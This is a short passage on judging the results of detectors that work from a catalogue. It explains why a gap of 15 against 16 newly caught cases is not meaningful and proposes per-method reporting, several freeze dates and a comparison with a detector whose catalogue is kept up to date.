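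The difference between 15 and 16 new cases is too small to mean anything. Even a larger difference could mislead if the 50 cases came from only two or three methods, because a detector that recognises one case of a method will probably recognise the others. The company should therefore report results for each method and repeat the test with several freeze dates.

A third detector could receive new catalogue entries as editors publish them. If it caught 30 of the 50 cases of new types, compared with 16 for the detector with the frozen catalogue, the updates would account for the additional 14. The company could check how many of the 20 missed cases happened before editors published the relevant entry, which would show how many more the detector might have caught with earlier publication.
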